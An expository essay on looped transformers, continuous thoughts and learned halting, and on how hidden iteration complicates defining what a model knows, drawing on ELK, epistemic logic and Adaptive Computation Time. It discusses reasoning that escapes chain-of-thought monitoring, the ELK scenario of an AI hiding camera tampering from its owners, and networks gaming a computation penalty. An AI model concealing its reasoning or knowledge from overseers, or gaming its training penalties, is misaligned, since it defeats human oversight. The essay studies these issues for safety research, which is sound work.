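# Latent recurrent reasoning and the definition of what a model knows

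## Forward passes, written reasoning and hidden iteration

Latent recurrent reasoning lets a neural network compute for longer before it answers. The network reruns some of its layers, or takes one of its internal states back in as input, without writing anything out. An ordinary language model performs a fixed number of steps for each word it produces, so if a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write out its working.

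A common test of what a model knows credits it with a fact if it gives the fact when asked, which in practice means within one run of the network or after a given number of written words. With hidden iteration, the amount of computation within a single run can vary, so the same model might fail a question after two internal rounds and get it right after ten.

### What one forward pass does

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. This vector is the hidden state at that position. It passes up through a stack of layers, and each layer updates it in two stages. Leaving out some details of scaling, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently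 Serial Problems*, write the two updates as:

> h ← h + attention(h)
> h ← h + feedforward(h)

Attention lets each position use information from itself and earlier positions. The layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the hidden state at each position. It compares the query at position i with the keys at positions 1 to i, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the values. The feed-forward network then works on each position separately. After the last layer, an output layer converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one token.

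The whole run from input to next-token prediction is a forward pass. The system then adds the chosen token to the input and begins another pass. To avoid recomputing every earlier position, it stores the keys and values that each layer has already produced in a key-value cache. Each new pass then computes only the newest position and looks up the stored keys and values for the earlier ones.

The cache is a kind of memory, but a model can't use it to carry a line of thought from token to token indefinitely, because layer 7 at a new position reads only what layer 7 stored at earlier ones. Nothing that layer 7 computes reaches layer 2. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the network as a grid, with layers stacked vertically and tokens running left to right, in which information can move up or right but never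 down. In a model with ten layers, a chain of dependent steps that stays inside the network is therefore at most ten layers long, and a longer prompt only adds more computation in parallel.

Real models run into this limit on quite small questions. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tested six open models, with between 32 and 80 layers, on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. The researchers decoded hidden states and found that Lennon tends to appear in the early layers, at the position where the song's title ends, and Ono in later layers, at the last position. They then collected cases in which a model answered each half correctly on its own but got the whole question wrong. In the 32-layer LLaMA 3 8B, the intermediate answer (Lennon in the example) first became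 decodable at layer 11.9 on average in the failures, against 8.9 in the successes. They argue that the first lookup can finish too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second. To test this, they copied a hidden state from a late layer into an earlier one and let the pass continue from there, a method they call back-patching. In up to 66% of the failures, some choice of layers produced the right answer.

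The 66% figure is generous because it counts a case as repaired if any pair of layers works, and nobody could choose the pair without already knowing the answer. The explanation is also disputed. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) attributes the effect to weak recall of the second fact in the shallow layers, which the patched state strengthens. On either account, the model could supply both facts but failed to combine them in one ordinary pass, and it succeeded after a second pass through some of the same layers. Biran and colleagues reasonably put "know" in quotation marks when they write about these models.

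### Why written reasoning lifts the limit

When a model writes a token, a result from the last layer is fed back into the first. An ordinary transformer has no other way to send information from later layers to earlier ones. A chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, does this repeatedly. In the example above, the model writes that the performer is John Lennon, and the second lookup then starts at the first layer, with every layer still available to it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe the text as working memory and argue that any sufficiently long series of steps has to pass through it.

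Li and colleagues prove a version of this. With no written steps, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, whatever the input length. With T written steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can compute, provided the width of its hidden state grows with the logarithm of the input length. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer can still solve only problems in AC⁰.

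They also trained small transformers on tasks such as composing permutations, where each shuffle is applied to the result of the previous one. The models needed great depth or failed without a chain of thought, but succeeded with one once their depth passed a low threshold.

The theorems cover inputs that grow while the depth stays fixed, so they don't settle what a particular deep model can do with a short question. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) derives the best accuracy that any transformer can reach on a task without the content of its chain, and compares trained models with that ceiling. On problems much like the permutation task, small transformers with a chain answered correctly every time at every input length, and fell to chance when the experimenters erased the chain. Transformers with no chain dropped to the ceiling once the input was too long for their depth. Open-weight reasoning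 models, given the same problem in words, also fell to the baseline without their chain.

None of these proofs requires the text to make sense to a person. According to Korbak and colleagues, it usually does because models are trained on human writing. This is valuable because a developer can check the chain for signs of misbehaviour, although some of the reasoning may never appear in it. The architecture guarantees only that long reasoning leaves some kind of trace, and even that isn't guaranteed if the network has another way to send results from later layers back to earlier ones.

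### Three ways to think longer without writing

Researchers have built several methods that move a model's intermediate computation into hidden states, so the model no longer has to put every step into words. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) groups these methods under the name latent reasoning.

A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before it emits a token. Take a ten-layer model in which layers 4 to 7 form a block that runs eight times:

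> prompt → layers 1–3 → [layers 4–7, eight times over] → layers 8–10 → next token

Each run of the block is a loop, and all eight loops happen within one forward pass. The effect resembles back-patching, except that the model was trained with the return path in place and nobody has to search for the right pair of layers. Every loop uses the same weights, so adding loops increases depth without adding parameters. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the looped model Huginn, reports large gains on reasoning tasks from additional loops, without written steps or special training data. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses the technique.

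A model can also keep the route that written reasoning takes and leave out the word. The hidden state from the top of the stack goes straight back in at the bottom, in the place where the next token's vector would have gone:

> prompt → layers 1–10 → hidden state → layers 1–10 → hidden state → layers 1–10 → next token

A hidden state that returns in this way is called a continuous thought. It can carry several half-finished possibilities at once, whereas a written token is a single choice from a fixed vocabulary. Continuous thoughts also add more serial computation than pause tokens, which are meaningless filler symbols that give a model extra positions to compute in. Each continuous thought adds another full trip through the stack, while a pause token adds only width because it brings nothing back from the top layer. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) lists the two together in its comparison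 of methods because both lengthen the sequence and keep the depth per token fixed.

In both of these designs somebody can fix the number of iterations in advance. The remaining form leaves the number to a halting rule, a procedure that decides after each round whether to stop:

> prompt → block → stop? no → block → stop? no → block → stop? yes → next token

The stopping rule may be a small trained component that outputs a probability of stopping, or a simple test of whether the state has nearly stopped changing. It can control the number of loops or continuous thoughts, so that number can differ between two questions, or between two tokens in the same sentence, and the person asking may never learn how many were used.

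### Passes, tokens and steps in a ten-layer model

Each application of a layer counts here as one serial step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a much finer unit, the elementary arithmetic operation. The counts below assume a one-token answer. In the halting-rule rows, the block is the whole ten-layer stack.

| Ten-layer model | Forward passes | Tokens written | Serial steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, answers at once | 1 | 1 | 10 |
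| Ordinary, writes five tokens of reasoning first | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Layers 4–7 looped eight times | 1 | 1 | 38 |
| Five continuous thoughts, then the answer | 6 | 1 | 60 |
| Halting rule, stops after 2 rounds | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Halting rule, stops after 12 rounds | 1 | 1 | 120 |

For the ordinary model, the counts of tokens, passes and steps are interchangeable. Six tokens take six passes and sixty steps, so a researcher who reports one count has given the other two. This is presumably why so few people say which one they mean.

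Looping increases the number of serial steps without adding passes. One pass contains 3 + (4 × 8) + 3 = 38 steps when the block runs eight times, and would contain 70 if it ran sixteen times. With continuous thoughts, passes and steps still rise together, but the token count stays at one. Under the halting rule, two questions that use the same number of passes and tokens can differ sixfold in serial steps. These forms can also be combined with written reasoning. If the looped model in the third row wrote five tokens of reasoning before its answer, it would take 6 × 38 = 228 steps.

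### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained model to report what it knows, even where people cannot check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces it with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and doctor the camera. If the system correctly predicts the doctored video, then in some sense it "knows" about the tampering, and its owners would like it to tell them. They can train it to answer questions in cases easy enough for people to check. But two different reporters would do equally well in that training. One translates the system's own picture of events into human terms, and the other works out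 what a human would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ exactly when the video is misleading.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem does not rule out methods that look inside the network, or methods that usually work.

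ELK needs to define what the model knows, because an honest report is one that matches it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and his co-authors wrote their report, offered prizes for strategies that would make models honestly answer questions whose right answer is "unambiguous and known by the model". In the vault example, the evidence that the model knows the answer is that its prediction was correct, which assumes that the system has finished predicting by the time anyone asks. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that one agent may infer more than another from the same information because it has more computing power, but they set this aside and assume that every agent makes the best use of its model of the world. That simplification is reasonable for their proof, but it leaves out differences in the amount of computation, which is what a looped model varies.

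Christiano and colleagues come closer to the problem when they imagine a predictor that runs algorithms of its own choosing in a "cognitive scratchspace". Knowledge can then arise both in the model that picked the algorithm and in the algorithm as it runs. The algorithm may contain no knowledge to find until it has run for long enough.

The no-CoT time horizon, an existing measure, is how long humans take to do tasks that a model solves half the time without writing any reasoning. Suppose that a looped model, also writing no reasoning, answers a question incorrectly after two loops, correctly after eight and incorrectly again after forty. Its weights are the same throughout, and each time it makes one forward pass and writes one token. If thinking time is a variable number of internal iterations, what is the right baseline for measuring "what the model knows"?

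## Six ways to tie knowledge to a budget

A person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win, even though the rules determine the answer. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses this example to introduce what the logician Jaakko Hintikka called the problem of logical omniscience. Most formal accounts of knowledge rule out this ignorance, because they imply that an agent that knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. On the usual definition, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every situation consistent with the agent's information. A theorem is true in every situation, so the agent already knows it, however long the proof.

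A looped model that gets a question wrong after two loops and right after eight is much like the chess player. Its weights and the prompt determine the answer from the start, and only the amount of computation changes.

### Believing something and being ready to believe it

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, distinguished explicit beliefs, which an agent actively holds to be true, from implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from the explicit ones. Logical omniscience is not a problem for implicit belief, which describes the agent's information rather than its thinking. Levesque proposed a weaker logic for explicit belief, in which an agent can believe p and believe that p implies q without believing q.

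The weaker logic also takes less computation. Suppose a user asks whether a statement follows from the facts in a database. For arbitrary statements of propositional logic, this problem is co-NP-complete, and no known method is fast in every case. Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), point out that Levesque's logic provides a substitute test. If the statements are in a certain standard form, the test runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Every consequence the test confirms does follow, but the test misses some. Levesque's agent therefore has a kind of budget, set by the inferences the logic leaves out rather than by a number of steps.

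Philosophers of mind draw a similar distinction between occurrent beliefs, which are at the front of someone's mind, and standing beliefs, which are not. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute whether or not she is watching one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the dispositional view, on which believing something means being disposed to act as though it were true. The believer would agree with it if asked, rely on it when planning, and show surprise if it turned out to be false.

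The limits of standing belief are unclear. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, imagines Cynthia, who has four bottles of beer in her fridge. She presumably believes that the fridge holds fewer than 100 bottles of beer, fewer than 101, and so on without end, but she can't have stored each of these beliefs separately. One reply is that she stores a few core beliefs, and that her other beliefs are whatever she could quickly derive from them.

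Schwitzgebel answers with an example about divisibility. A number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3, so anyone who knows the rule can quickly work out that 112 is not. Yet most people didn't believe this about 112 before they added the digits; they were only disposed to believe it. Schwitzgebel cites Robert Audi, who in 1994 distinguished dispositional beliefs, which a person already has, from dispositions to believe, which are a readiness to form a belief once the question comes up.

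Audi's distinction fits a looped model fairly well. After two loops on a question that needs three, the model has made progress toward the answer but doesn't have it yet. Schwitzgebel grants that the border is fuzzy. He also doubts that anyone could test which of Cynthia's beliefs she stores and which she derives, because her reply time depends partly on how long she takes to process the words. This is easier to test in a looped model, because a researcher can try to decode the state after each loop.

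### Knowledge as something the agent computes

Halpern, Moses and Vardi wanted an account for agents that act. An agent can base its actions only on what it explicitly knows, and it has to compute that knowledge first. They therefore give each agent a local state with two parts: local data ℓ, which is the information it has, and a local algorithm A. The algorithm takes a statement φ together with the data and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". This yields two kinds of knowledge:

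> implicit: φ is true in every situation in which the agent's local state is the same
> algorithmic: A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes"

Here "No" means that the agent doesn't know φ, though φ may still be true, and "?" means that the algorithm can't determine the answer. The definition so far allows an algorithm to return "Yes" for falsehoods, so the second line defines a kind of belief. It becomes knowledge if the algorithm is sound, meaning that its "Yes" and "No" are always right. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because an algorithm that always returns "?" is sound.

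Encryption shows the difference between implicit and algorithmic knowledge. Suppose two agents receive the same encrypted message and only one holds the key. Both implicitly know the contents, because the encrypted text determines the original. Only the agent with the key has an efficient way to compute them, so only that agent has algorithmic knowledge. Halpern and colleagues remark that the other agent's implicit knowledge would probably be of no practical use to it.

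Putting the algorithm inside the agent's state blocks a cheat. For any yes-or-no question, either an algorithm that always answers "Yes" or one that always answers "No" is right. The agent could run either, but it doesn't have the answer unless it knows which one to run. Loop counts allow the same cheat. If a model is right after eight loops but wrong after two or forty, a researcher who tries every count and keeps the best one has supplied part of the answer herself, as happened with back-patching.

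Halpern and colleagues also noticed that their framework measures time in both rounds and machine instructions. A round is whatever unit of activity suits the modeller, such as the time a process needs to send a message to all the others. In the formal definition, the algorithm always finishes within one round, however many instructions it needs, so they require the modeller to pick algorithms that fit into one round and to split longer ones over several. A forward pass is the natural round for a language model, but in a looped transformer that round gets longer when the model runs more loops.

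Step-logic, an earlier framework by Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis, avoids the mismatch by having the agent carry out one step of reasoning at each time step and know only what it has deduced so far. Halpern and colleagues treat this as a special case of their system, in which a trivial algorithm checks whether a statement is on the list of those already deduced.

### A reasonable amount of time

Robert Stalnaker, whom Aaronson quotes, found a problem that limiting effort doesn't solve. Many people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance by working out 40² − 3², but far fewer can find the prime factors of 1591. The two answers have the same content, so it is unclear whether someone who can do only the multiplication knows the factors. Stalnaker objects that the theorist wants to say what a person knows even when nobody is asking, but can judge this only by the person's ability to answer questions.

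Aaronson responds by treating "knowing how" as more basic than "knowing that". He describes knowing Spanish, or the rules of bridge, as having an internal algorithm that answers a large family of questions, and he suggests adding that it must do so "in a reasonable amount of time". On this view, it isn't puzzling that the person in Stalnaker's example has a fast method for multiplying but none for factoring.

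Aaronson reaches the proviso about time through the idea of a known prime. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" also specifies exactly one number, which is certainly prime, and a program could find it in a number of steps that a mathematician can bound in advance. But few people would call it a known prime. He explains that an algorithm can print the digits of 2ᵏ − 1 in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits, whereas he knew of no comparably fast algorithm that provably finds the next prime after it.

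Aaronson uses "reasonable" to mean polynomial. In 1965 Alan Cobham wrote axioms for the functions a machine can compute efficiently. Under these axioms, addition and multiplication are efficient, and so are one efficient computation followed by another and a restricted form of repetition. The axioms generate exactly the functions computable in polynomial time. An agent can therefore know how to do everything its basic skills imply without knowing how to compute everything.

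Aaronson raises objections to his own proposal. People find it hard to tell whether a large number is composite, but trivial if the number ends in 0, so whether someone counts as knowing that 432,150 is composite depends on which kind of question they recognise it as. Chess is a worse problem, because perfect play on an ordinary board would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, which is a constant, and every constant counts as polynomial. Aaronson concludes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, except in the limiting case of questions that grow without bound.

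The chess objection matters a good deal for looped models. Aaronson likes the line between polynomial and exponential time partly because it ignores small differences, such as that between n and 2n steps, which he thinks depend too much on technology and modelling choices. The difference between two loops and eight is of this kind. Complexity theory can help explain why some answers can't be reached on any sensible budget, but it gives no reason to prefer one small loop count to another.

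It is also unclear whether a theory of knowledge should go into such detail. In 2026, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wrote that he would like a model of belief on which some information is harder to access than the rest, ideally without any commitment to the agent's cognitive architecture. He says it isn't obvious that this is possible, because the facts to be explained may be lower-level ones with no simple pattern. A definition of knowledge that uses a loop count does commit itself to facts about architecture, since a loop count is clearly one.

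### What "knows" means in the ELK report

Christiano and colleagues base their use of "knows" on correct prediction. To make this concrete, they suppose that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a graph of variables whose arrows show which depend on which. The predictor fixes the variables for the first part of the video and the planned actions, computes the joint probability distribution of all the others, and reads off the rest of the video. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere in that distribution.

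On this view, the model knows what its finished inference contains. The honest reporter, called the direct translator, only has to put those contents into human terms. For example, a person might have a single variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor has one for every point in the room, so the translator checks the points until it finds the diamond. An appendix describes a more realistic predictor that encodes its inference as a list of numbers, z, which the reporter uses to answer questions.

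But a network that computed the distribution by repeated approximation would have a different distribution after each round, and a looped model would produce a new z after every loop. The first few values of z might not include the tampering. The argument from prediction shows that the information was there by the time the model produced the video, but not how much earlier anyone could have found it.

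Christiano and colleagues accept that real predictors will be messier and may use deductive reasoning or do some learning internally. They touch on extra computation when discussing manipulation, where they would like to ask the system what an adversary could have done but didn't. They write that the system must in some sense be reasoning about the answers, but that getting them may be "an additional step beyond ELK". They don't say how much extra computation would make an answer new reasoning rather than a report of what the system already knows.

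Leaving this open is reasonable if the main difficulty is elsewhere. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the abstract of a talk on the report, Christiano argues that success would be valuable even if it covered only "straightforward" cases, where there is little doubt about what the model knows. But with hidden iteration, there can be doubt about what the model knows even in a case as simple as a date of birth.

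### A general form

The accounts above can all fit one template:

> Model M knows the answer to q at budget b if readout R gives it reliably after b.

Or, with the vague word spelled out:

> Pr[ R(s(q′, b)) = a(q′) ] ≥ 1 − ε

Here s(q′, b) is the model's state after using budget b on question q′, a(q′) is the right answer, and ε is the error rate the researcher will tolerate. The questions q′ are rewordings of q. A researcher who cares about know-how in Aaronson's sense could also include similar questions with different answers, but would then have to decide which questions are similar, as with 432,150.

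Some tolerance for error, ε, is unavoidable because models make mistakes. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) extends the earlier framework to randomised algorithms whose answers may be wrong, and treats a "Yes" as evidence for the fact. A question with two possible answers needs a stricter ε than one with thousands, because a random guess between two answers is right half the time.

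The readout needs its own limit. If a model's state contains a poet's name and a probe has memorised poets' dates of birth, the probe will report a date that the model has not retrieved. Even the direct translator does some computation when it searches the room for the diamond. The safest choice for R is usually the model's own output layer because it is part of the model, though it can miss information that the state holds in another format.

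The researcher also has to fix the budget before anyone sees the answer. Otherwise, the researcher is again choosing between the algorithm that always answers "Yes" and the one that always answers "No".

### Six budgets and one question

In the ten-layer model from the earlier table, layers 4–7 form the repeated block. Suppose each loop makes exactly one lookup, and someone asks when the husband of the author of *Frankenstein* was born. The first loop gets from the novel to Mary Shelley, the second from her to Percy Shelley, and the third from him to 1792. After that, the model has nothing left to look up and its state stops changing.

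The model can also write a name down and carry on from there in the next pass. A pass with n loops takes 6 + 4n serial steps, because the other six layers run once each. If every name or year is one token, the same model can reach 1792 in several ways:

| Loops in each pass | Names written before the answer | Forward passes | Serial steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 28 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 18 |

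**One forward pass.** Under this definition, the model knows whatever it gets right in a single pass. Researchers use this definition more often than they defend it. Biran and colleagues relied on it for their two-part questions. It works well enough for an ordinary transformer, since every pass is the same size. In the *Frankenstein* case, it doesn't settle whether the model knows the date, because a pass with two loops ends at Percy Shelley and a pass with three ends at 1792. Someone could count the loop setting as part of M, but then the same weights would make up two models, only one of which knows the date, and they would differ only in their loop setting.

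The budget can be **a number of tokens**. The theorem by Li and colleagues classifies problems by how many steps a transformer writes, so a token budget is a natural measure of what a transformer can compute. The definition of knowledge based on it is constructed here for comparison, and the closest existing measure is the no-CoT time horizon, which sets the number of reasoning tokens at zero. With one loop per pass, the model must write two names before it can give the date, so it knows the date at a budget of two tokens but not at one. With three loops per pass, it knows the date at a budget of zero.

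The budget can be a **serial depth**, the number of steps that must happen one after another. The closest older idea is step-logic, in which an agent knows what it has deduced by step n, although an inference is a much more meaningful unit than one application of a layer. A serial-depth definition separates cases that the one-pass definition treats as the same. One pass with two loops takes 14 steps and does not reach the date, while one pass with three loops takes 18 and does.

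It still matters how the model uses the steps. If it has 18 and uses them for writing, it will complete one ten-step pass, write "Mary Shelley", and run out partway through the next. Somebody also has to choose the number 18, and the only obvious reason to choose it is that it gives the right result here.

**Everything between two pieces of readable text.** Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose opaque serial depth as a measure of how much reasoning a network could do without producing readable text. Using it to define knowledge is again a construction. Under this definition, a model knows whatever it could work out between one piece of readable text and the next if it used all the serial computation its architecture allows. If the architecture allows eight loops, the model knows the date as soon as it has the question, but if it allows two, the model knows the date only once "Percy Shelley"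 appears in the text.

The definition closely fits the worry behind ELK, since an overseer wants to know what a system might have worked out before anyone could see it. But it describes the most a model could work out, so a model that is allowed eight loops but in practice always runs two would count as knowing the date, even though it never works it out.

**The budget is whatever the halting rule allows.** The model runs until its own rule stops it, as in networks with learned halting, and it knows what it can then answer. This is close to the definition from Halpern and colleagues, in which an agent's local algorithm must terminate and the agent knows whatever the algorithm returns "Yes" for. A rule that stops the model only once it has a date lets it reach 1792, while a rule trained mostly on questions with two lookups might stop it at Percy Shelley.

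A developer who retrained only the small stopping component could therefore change what the model knows without altering any stored fact. Halpern and colleagues give an example that makes this seem less odd. An expert blackjack player and a novice can see the same cards and still know different things about the next move, because they perform different computations on what they see.

**The state the iteration settles on.** The model loops until another loop would change nothing, and it knows what it can answer from that final state. Fixed-point models work this way, but as an account of knowledge this is a third construction. Halpern and colleagues summarise a precursor by Kurt Konolige, in which an agent has a base set of statements and a set of inference rules, and knows whatever she could deduce from the statements using the rules. A machine that applied the rules repeatedly until nothing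 new appeared would end up with exactly what the agent knows, provided the process ended.

The *Frankenstein* model counts as knowing the date because its state settles on 1792. This assumes that the model stops looking things up once it reaches the date. If a fourth loop instead went from 1792 to an event of that year, and a fifth to a person involved in that event, the state would never settle on the date. The model would then count as not knowing it, even though anyone could read the date from the state after three loops.

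### Reporting a curve

The alternative is to report accuracy at every budget instead of choosing one. On the question about Percy Shelley, the model is wrong after one or two loops and right from the third onward. A set of questions gives a more useful curve. If 40 questions out of 100 need one lookup, 35 need two and 25 need three, the model scores 40% after one loop, 75% after two and 100% after three. Papers on looped models already report results at several loop counts, but they present them as measures of performance rather than as a way to define knowledge.

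A curve avoids an arbitrary cut-off and shows when extra loops start to make answers worse. But it plots averages, so if the eighth loop corrects ten answers and spoils ten others, the curve stays flat. The researcher must also still choose what to put on the horizontal axis. The three routes to 1792 use 30, 28 and 18 serial steps and write out two, one and no names respectively, so the same model would look different on a curve plotted against tokens than on one plotted against steps.

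It also doesn't tell an overseer whether the model knew about the tampering when it chose the plan. For that, someone has to find the point on the curve that matches the computing the model did before it chose. The right budget may depend on the purpose. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (2007), compare four formal treatments of the older problem and complain that other writers had largely ignored how to choose one for a given application. Much the same complaint applies to people who report what a model knows without giving a budget.

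### Two tests for a definition

A definition is too narrow if it doesn't count as knowledge a conclusion that the model can act on. This test follows from Halpern and colleagues' premise that an agent can act only on what it explicitly knows, and it fits the dispositional view of belief. Suppose the *Frankenstein* model sorts biographies by the subject's century of birth. It runs three loops and files the biography of Mary Shelley's husband under the eighteenth century. Under a definition that stops after one loop, the model doesn't know when he was born, even though it used the date to sort his biography.

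The test is harder to apply than it looks, because a model can take the right action for the wrong reason. *Frankenstein* came out in 1818, so a model that had never heard of Percy Shelley could guess that the author's husband was born in the eighteenth century. To rule this out, a researcher would have to interfere with the lookup, for instance by replacing the decoded date with a later one, and see whether the model moved the book to another shelf. A model that fails to act on a conclusion may also still have it, like the Muscovite in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy who believes in 1937 that Stalin's purges are wrong but gives no sign of it.

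A definition of knowledge is too wide if it counts everything computable in unlimited time as known. With enough steps, the agent without the key can read the encrypted message, and a machine can play perfect chess. A looped model has a state of limited size, so it can't compute everything, but it could still count as knowing far too much. If each loop of the *Frankenstein* model could also try one possible divisor, then with enough loops it would know the factors of any number that fits in its state, even if finding them took centuries.

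The definitions based on tokens and on serial depth pass or fail this second test depending on the limit chosen. The other four need a separate cap. A single pass is a small budget only if the number of loops is limited, and the same is true of the computation between two pieces of text. Without a cap, a model could also run for centuries before its halting rule stops it or its state settles.

The halting-rule definition has an advantage over the settled-state definition on the first test, provided that the researcher questions the model under the same halting rule it uses when it acts. If a model sorts books after three loops but would need fifty to settle, it acts long before it reaches the state that contains its knowledge under the settled-state definition.

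To satisfy both tests, a cap must allow at least as much computation as the model does before it acts. For the *Frankenstein* question, that means at least three loops. Neither test gives an exact upper limit, because nobody can say at which loop a slow calculation stops being something the model knows and becomes something it could find out.

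## Adaptive Computation Time and PonderNet: networks that decide when to stop

A network can learn when to stop computing, so the researcher doesn't have to choose the cap on computation. Under the halting-rule definition, the network knows whatever it can answer when it stops. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced a method that later halting rules build on. Graves designed it for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state from each item to the next.

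### Halting values, the remainder and the ponder cost

An ordinary recurrent network updates its state once per item. With Adaptive Computation Time (ACT), it can update the state several times before it moves on. After update n, the network computes a provisional output yⁿ from its state sⁿ. An extra component, the halting unit, turns the same state into a number between 0 and 1:

> hⁿ = σ(W·sⁿ + b)

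W and b are learned, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network adds up these halting values and stops at step N, the first step where the total reaches 1 − ε. Graves set ε to 0.01. Without ε, the network could never stop after a single update, because σ never quite reaches 1.

The halting values double as weights. Each step before the last is weighted by its own halting value, and the last step gets the remainder, R, which is whatever is left of 1:

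> R = 1 − (h¹ + … + hᴺ⁻¹)

The network outputs the weighted average of its provisional outputs and carries the weighted average of its states to the next item. Suppose the halting values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. Their total passes 0.99 at the third step, so N is 3 and R is 0.6.

| Step | Halting value | Running total | Weight | Output at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
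| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The output is (0.1 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.6 × 0.9) = 0.68.

Without a penalty on computation, a network trained this way tends to compute for as long as it can, since extra steps help it avoid errors. Graves therefore adds a ponder cost of N + R, multiplied by a time penalty τ, to the training loss. In the example, the ponder cost is 3.6. N changes only in whole steps, so gradient-based training can't reduce it directly. The algorithm treats N as a constant and reduces R by raising the earlier halting values. If the first two rose to 0.4 and 0.6, the network would stop after two steps.

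### Which number is the model's answer?

No single step produced 0.68. If 0 means "no" and 1 means "yes", the third step's output was a much firmer "yes" than the network's final output. The average can even be a "no" when the last step favours "yes". With step outputs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and the same weights, the network would output 0.43.

The average is the best candidate for the answer, because the network outputs it and the training loss is computed from it. It also fits the general form of the definition, in which a readout decodes a state. Graves's output layer is linear, so decoding each state and averaging the results gives the same number as averaging the states and decoding once. The averaged state therefore yields 0.68, but the network forms that state only after it has stopped.

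Graves assumed that a blend of two states would have a blend of their properties. He also expected the weights to concentrate on one step as training went on, which would make the problem disappear, but they don't always do so. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained looped language models on a weighted mixture of up to eight iterations. When they decoded only the state at which a token stopped, the loss rose by about 0.2 bits per byte of text, close to the 0.24 gap between their smallest model (140 million parameters) and their largest (1.3 billion). In these models, the last step is a worse guide to what the model can do than the mixture. *AdaLoop* (2026) still uses Graves's weighted average, in an audio language model with a limit of eight iterations.

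The weights also don't show which step mattered most. When Graves penalized networks for the expected number of steps instead of the total, they learned to "cheat" by putting most of the weight on the first step, continuing to compute, and making the vectors at the last step large enough to dominate the average.

Decoding every step can reveal answers that ACT's averaging hides. Neumann, Stenetorp and Riedel (2016), in *Learning to Reason with Adaptive Computation*, used ACT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their model took five steps on average and was right 82.7% of the time, against 76.2%, 81.7% and 81.0% with the number fixed at two, four and eight. They credit the improvement over fixed steps to the averaging. In one example the model answered incorrectly but would have been right had it stopped after one step, so whether it knew the answer depends on whether it is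 limited to one step or follows its own halting rule.

### What the extra steps achieved

Graves tested ACT on four artificial tasks, counting a sequence as wrong if any part of the output was wrong.

In the parity task, the network received 64 numbers at once, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and had to say whether the number of 1s was odd. Without ACT it was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. In the logic task, the network had to apply up to ten logical operations in a row to each input, and each result was carried over to the next input. ACT reduced errors from about 20% to nearly zero for penalties up to 0.01.

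On addition of numbers with up to five digits, the ACT networks made no errors at any penalty he tried. The number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of digits, as in long addition by hand. On the harder task of sorting up to 15 numbers, the error fell from about 12% to 6%, and the best networks used around nine times as much computation.

By contrast, ACT barely changed the error when networks predicted the next character of Wikipedia text, but the networks did take more steps at the spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops. The number of steps was not simply a measure of difficulty, because the networks took no extra steps on ID numbers, which are hard to predict but where more computation doesn't help.

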